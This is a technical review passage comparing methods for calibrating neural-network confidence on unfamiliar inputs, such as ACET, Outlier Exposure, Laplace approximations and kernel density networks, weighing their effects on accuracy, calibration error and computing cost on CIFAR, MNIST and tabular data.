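Most inputs to a deployed model resemble its training data, so a remedy for distant inputs is hard to justify if it makes the model much worse on familiar ones. Dey and colleagues write that existing methods for calibrating confidence on unfamiliar inputs generally calibrate it poorly on familiar ones. The published results support this for some methods and contradict it for others. Losses of accuracy are usually small, but a few are severe.

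In the following table, only the two figures within a cell are comparable. The rows come from tests published between 2019 and 2025, and the networks differ far more from one another than most remedies differ from ordinary training. For example, the accuracy of the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 ranges from 91% to 98%.

| Remedy | Test and model | Data | Accuracy (%), without and with | ECE, without and with | Added computing |
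|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | Hein and colleagues, 2019, LeNet | MNIST | 99.49 to 99.26 | Not measured | 2 training passes per image instead of 1 |
| ACET | Same test, LeNet | MNIST | 99.49 to 99.34 | Not measured | About 42 training passes per image |
| ACET | Same test, ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 91.13 to 91.56 | Not measured | As above |
| ACET | Same test, ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.03 to 67.76 | Not measured | As above |
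| ACET | Dey and colleagues, 2025, vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 98.06 to 98.23 | 0.01 to 0.01 | About two days on GPUs |
| ACET | Same test and model | CIFAR-100 | 86.72 to 85.07 | 0.10 to 0.11 | As above |
| Outlier Exposure | Same test and model | CIFAR-100 | 86.72 to 86.09 | 0.10 to 0.03 | About an hour on GPUs |
| Kernel density network | Same test and model | CIFAR-10 | 98.06 to 97.45 | 0.01 to 0.00 | A few minutes on CPUs |
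| Kernel density network | Same test and model | CIFAR-100 | 86.72 to 85.46 | 0.10 to 0.02 | As above |
| Last-layer Laplace | Kristiadi and colleagues, 2020, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Unchanged with two classes, by proof | Lower with ten classes | Predictions about 40% slower |
| RBF layer | Barbu and Mou, 2021, ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.01 to 81.60 | Not measured | Not measured |

### Training on noise

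In the 2019 tests, ACET's effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Its test error was 8.44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training, and 0.66% on MNIST, compared with 0.51%. Each test set had 10,000 images, so ACET made 43 fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 15 more on MNIST. Two equally good networks that made their mistakes independently would typically differ by about 40 mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 11 on MNIST. On SVHN the two errors were practically equal, at 3.52% and 3.53%.

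The loss of accuracy is clearer in the 2025 comparison, where ACET lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 86.72% to 85.07%, although it slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dey and colleagues report a spread of 0.01 over five runs for the 85.07% figure. This probably means one percentage point, so chance may explain part of the drop.

ACET's main drawback is longer training. Its 40-step search around each noise image raises the number of passes through the network from one to about 42 per training image. CEDA skips the search and needs only two passes. Neither method slows predictions, because the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

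### Why a Laplace approximation can keep accuracy and lose confidence

With two classes, the Laplace approximation divides the logit by √(1 + (π/8)·v), where v is the logit's variance. This never changes the logit's sign, so the predicted class stays the same. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this both for uncertainty in all layers and for uncertainty in only the last layer.

The division lowers confidence on familiar inputs. With the last-layer version, average confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4% on two-class MNIST and from 96.3% to 76.4% on two-class CIFAR-10. Reducing a single prediction's confidence from 99.9% to 79.4% means dividing its logit by about 5.1, which requires a variance of about 64. If the MNIST network classifies about 99% of these digits correctly, its average confidence is now about 20 percentage points too low.

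This loss doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect users who act on the probabilities. Suppose a hospital reviews every patient whose predicted risk of death exceeds 20%. If the approximation divides the logits by 3, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 32%. The model still predicts survival, but the hospital now has to review the patient.

With more than two classes, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a network's logits are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and only the second is uncertain, with equal chances of being 10.8 or −9.2. The trained network predicts the first class, but the averaged probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.23, which favour the second.

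Confidence fell less in the ten-class tests. The last-layer version lowered average confidence from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.2% to 98.4% on MNIST. On MNIST, the diagonal approximation for all layers lowered it to 84.5%, which is too low for a network that classifies nearly all the digits correctly.

Kristiadi and colleagues also report calibration errors. The last-layer version reduced the error from 13.1 to 3.6 on CIFAR-10, matching temperature scaling. It also improved calibration on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST, where the error rose from 6.7 to 6.9.

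These values can't be ordinary ECE in percent. If average confidence on MNIST is 99.2%, ECE is at most 0.8% plus the network's error rate, and for a network of this kind that sum is far below 6.7%. The calculation may have given every bin the same weight, however few images it contained. The values can still be used to compare methods on the same dataset, but they can't be compared with the ECEs in the table.

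### Sampling one layer or all of them

The time a Laplace approximation takes depends mostly on how many layers it treats as uncertain. The next table gives the seconds needed to prepare each method for CIFAR-10 and to classify the test images of three datasets.

| Method | Preparation, CIFAR-10 | Prediction, MNIST | Prediction, CIFAR-10 | Prediction, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
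| Last layer only | 23.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| All layers, diagonal | 22.9 | 7.3 | 100.0 | 260.6 |
| All layers, Kronecker | 78.1 | 21.5 | 151.0 | 392.8 |

The last-layer version runs the hidden layers once per image and repeats only the final step for each of 100 samples. The other two draw 20 complete networks and run the image through each. On CIFAR-10, the Kronecker version takes about 126 times as long as the ordinary network.

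A full covariance matrix can take too much memory even for a single layer. A last layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes has about two million weights, so its full covariance matrix has about 4 × 10¹² entries and takes roughly 17 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The Kronecker form replaces this matrix with one for the inputs and one for the classes, which together have about five million entries.

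### Why a kernel density network changes some decisions

A kernel density network replaces the original network's class probabilities, so it can also change the predicted class. Within a region, the original network scores each class with an affine function of the input, so the border between two classes can run through the region. The kernel density network uses the same Gaussian for every class there, so if the classes are equally common, it predicts one class throughout the region, the one with the largest weighted share of examples.

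If a region contains two examples of class A on its left side and one of class B on its right, the original network can classify all three correctly, but the kernel density network assigns the whole region to A unless examples from similar regions change the result. If the classes are not equally common, the decision can also change with distance, because the kernel density network predicts the most common class once the Gaussian has decayed to nearly zero.

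In the 2025 comparison, accuracy fell on all three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 98.06% to 97.45%, which raised the number of mistakes per 10,000 images from 194 to 255, an increase of nearly a third. On CIFAR-100 the number of mistakes rose by about a tenth, and on SVHN accuracy fell from 93.52% to 92.84%.

In return, the kernel density network is better calibrated. It lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.10 to 0.02 and average confidence in wrong CIFAR-10 predictions from 0.76 to 0.65, which makes mistakes easier to catch. But sigmoid regression, a much simpler adjustment, also reached an ECE of 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and kept accuracy at 86.61%. Whether the kernel density network is worth using therefore depends on how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

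The results on 45 tabular datasets were more favourable. The forest and network versions were on average at least as accurate as the original models. Their calibration was better than that of the original models at every sample size, and about as good as that from isotonic and sigmoid regression. Dey and colleagues report the median change and the range for the middle half of the datasets, so large losses on a few datasets would barely affect the summary.

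The original models were also easy to improve on. They used the same settings for every dataset: each forest had 500 trees of unlimited depth, and each network had four hidden layers of 1,000 units. Practitioners would normally tune these settings, and a forest with larger leaves might already be better calibrated.

### What comparing all pairs costs

To build a kernel density model, the algorithm calculates the similarity of every pair of training examples. There are 1.25 billion pairs with 50,000 examples and 500 billion with a million, so 20 times as much data means 400 times as many pairs.

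Each comparison could also be very slow if done path by path, because a network with four layers of 1,000 units has 10¹² paths from input to output. Multiplying together each layer's share of matching units gives the same similarity and requires checking only 4,000 units. Dey and colleagues used this shortcut and parallel processing to reduce the running time from days to minutes.

On a laptop, training took 200 seconds with 10,000 examples and 40,000 units. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs of examples, a million examples would take about 23 days. Prediction also slows as the training set grows, because the model has to search up to n occupied regions for the most similar one. For vision transformers, the researchers avoid part of the computation by applying the method only to the last fully connected layers.

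The few minutes in the first table are not directly comparable with ACET's two days, because ACET's time covers training a network, while a kernel density network starts from one that is already trained.

### Mixtures and extra classes

Meinke and Hein's density mixture does not change a given classifier's decisions. However, they train the classifier together with the densities and on unrelated images, so it can differ from an ordinary one. They report no loss of performance on the original task.

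The mixture lowers confidence on ordinary data by an amount that depends on λ, the assumed ratio of background to familiar inputs. In the earlier example, raising λ from 1 to 10 would lower confidence at x = 1 from 0.71 to 0.61. Meinke and Hein write that λ should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions would be, but they set it to 1.

Even at that setting, the mixture's confidence was below 0.11 on 529 CIFAR-10 test images. If the classifier labels 90% of them correctly, they add about 0.04 to the ECE, which is more than the vision transformer's calibration error on all of CIFAR-10 before any remedy.

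The mixture adds little computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, it multiplies the 3,072 pixel values by a fixed matrix, which takes about nine million multiplications, and then measures the distance to 200 centres. A ResNet usually performs hundreds of millions of multiplications per image.

The certified successor by Meinke and colleagues also preserves a given classifier's decisions, but its second network makes every prediction slower. Their paper's title calls the guarantee "(almost) for free". That description is reasonable for the predicted class, but less so for confidence on familiar images, which needed a correction.

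Rashid and colleagues' extra class for unfamiliar inputs needs only one more output, so it hardly slows prediction. Adding it also leaves the ranking of the original classes unchanged if the other weights stay fixed. But when the extra class scores highest on a familiar input, the user gets no answer. Their tests set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images, which means it refuses 500 of every 10,000. These refusals can matter more than an accuracy loss of half a percentage point.

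### Whether far-field remedies generally do harm

The strongest evidence of harm comes from methods that replace much of the network or its training. The RBF layer in Barbu and Mou's test roughly tripled the number of mistakes on CIFAR-10, and Bayes-by-Backprop was by far the worst method at predicting deaths in intensive care. But DUQ, which also has an RBF output layer, was nearly as accurate as the ordinary ResNet, so distance-sensitive units don't have to reduce accuracy much if training succeeds.

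Dey and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that ACET, Outlier Exposure and ODIN worsen the calibration of the original vision transformer. (ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters each input to make familiar and unfamiliar ones easier to tell apart.) Of the nine cases, covering three methods on three datasets, ECE rose in four, stayed the same to two decimals in three and fell in two. Both improvements were on CIFAR-100, where Outlier Exposure reduced ECE from 0.10 to 0.03 and ODIN reduced it to 0.04.

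One reason is that the original CIFAR-100 network must have been underconfident on many images. If its ECE of 0.10 had come entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence would have been 0.97. But it was wrong on about 13% of the images, with an average confidence of only 0.46 on those, so its overall average can't have been above 0.93. ACET's ECE was nearly the same, at 0.11, but its average confidence on wrong answers was 0.84. Networks with similar ECEs can thus have opposite faults, and a method that raises confidence may improve ECE on one and worsen it on another.

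Recalibration can also remove much of the difference between methods. In tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, ACET had higher calibration errors than ordinary training on three of four datasets. The differences nearly vanished after they chose a temperature for each network using held-out images.

| Data | Ordinary | ACET | Ordinary with temperature | ACET with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.7 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
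| CIFAR-10 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| SVHN | 10.1 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The temperature adjustment worked less well for Outlier Exposure, reducing its calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 25.0 to 19.4. In the 2025 comparison, however, Outlier Exposure greatly improved calibration on CIFAR-100. The two tests used different networks, so neither result establishes how Outlier Exposure affects calibration in general.

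Tuning matters for Laplace approximations too. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance using an objective that rewarded low confidence on noise, with a weight of 0.25. A larger weight would favour lower confidence everywhere. But confidence can fall sharply far from the data without falling much near it. When they added the last-layer version to an ACET network, average confidence on noise inputs scaled by 2,000 fell from 100.0% to 16.0%, while confidence on CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 97.3% to 96.7%.

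Holding out data for calibration or validation can leave less for training. Dey and colleagues fitted each model on 70% of the training data and calibrated it on the rest, while Kristiadi and colleagues kept all the training data by taking their validation images from the test set. A user has no labelled test set to borrow from. With a table of 500 patients, reserving 30% leaves 350 for training, and the resulting loss of accuracy could be larger than the differences between the remedies.
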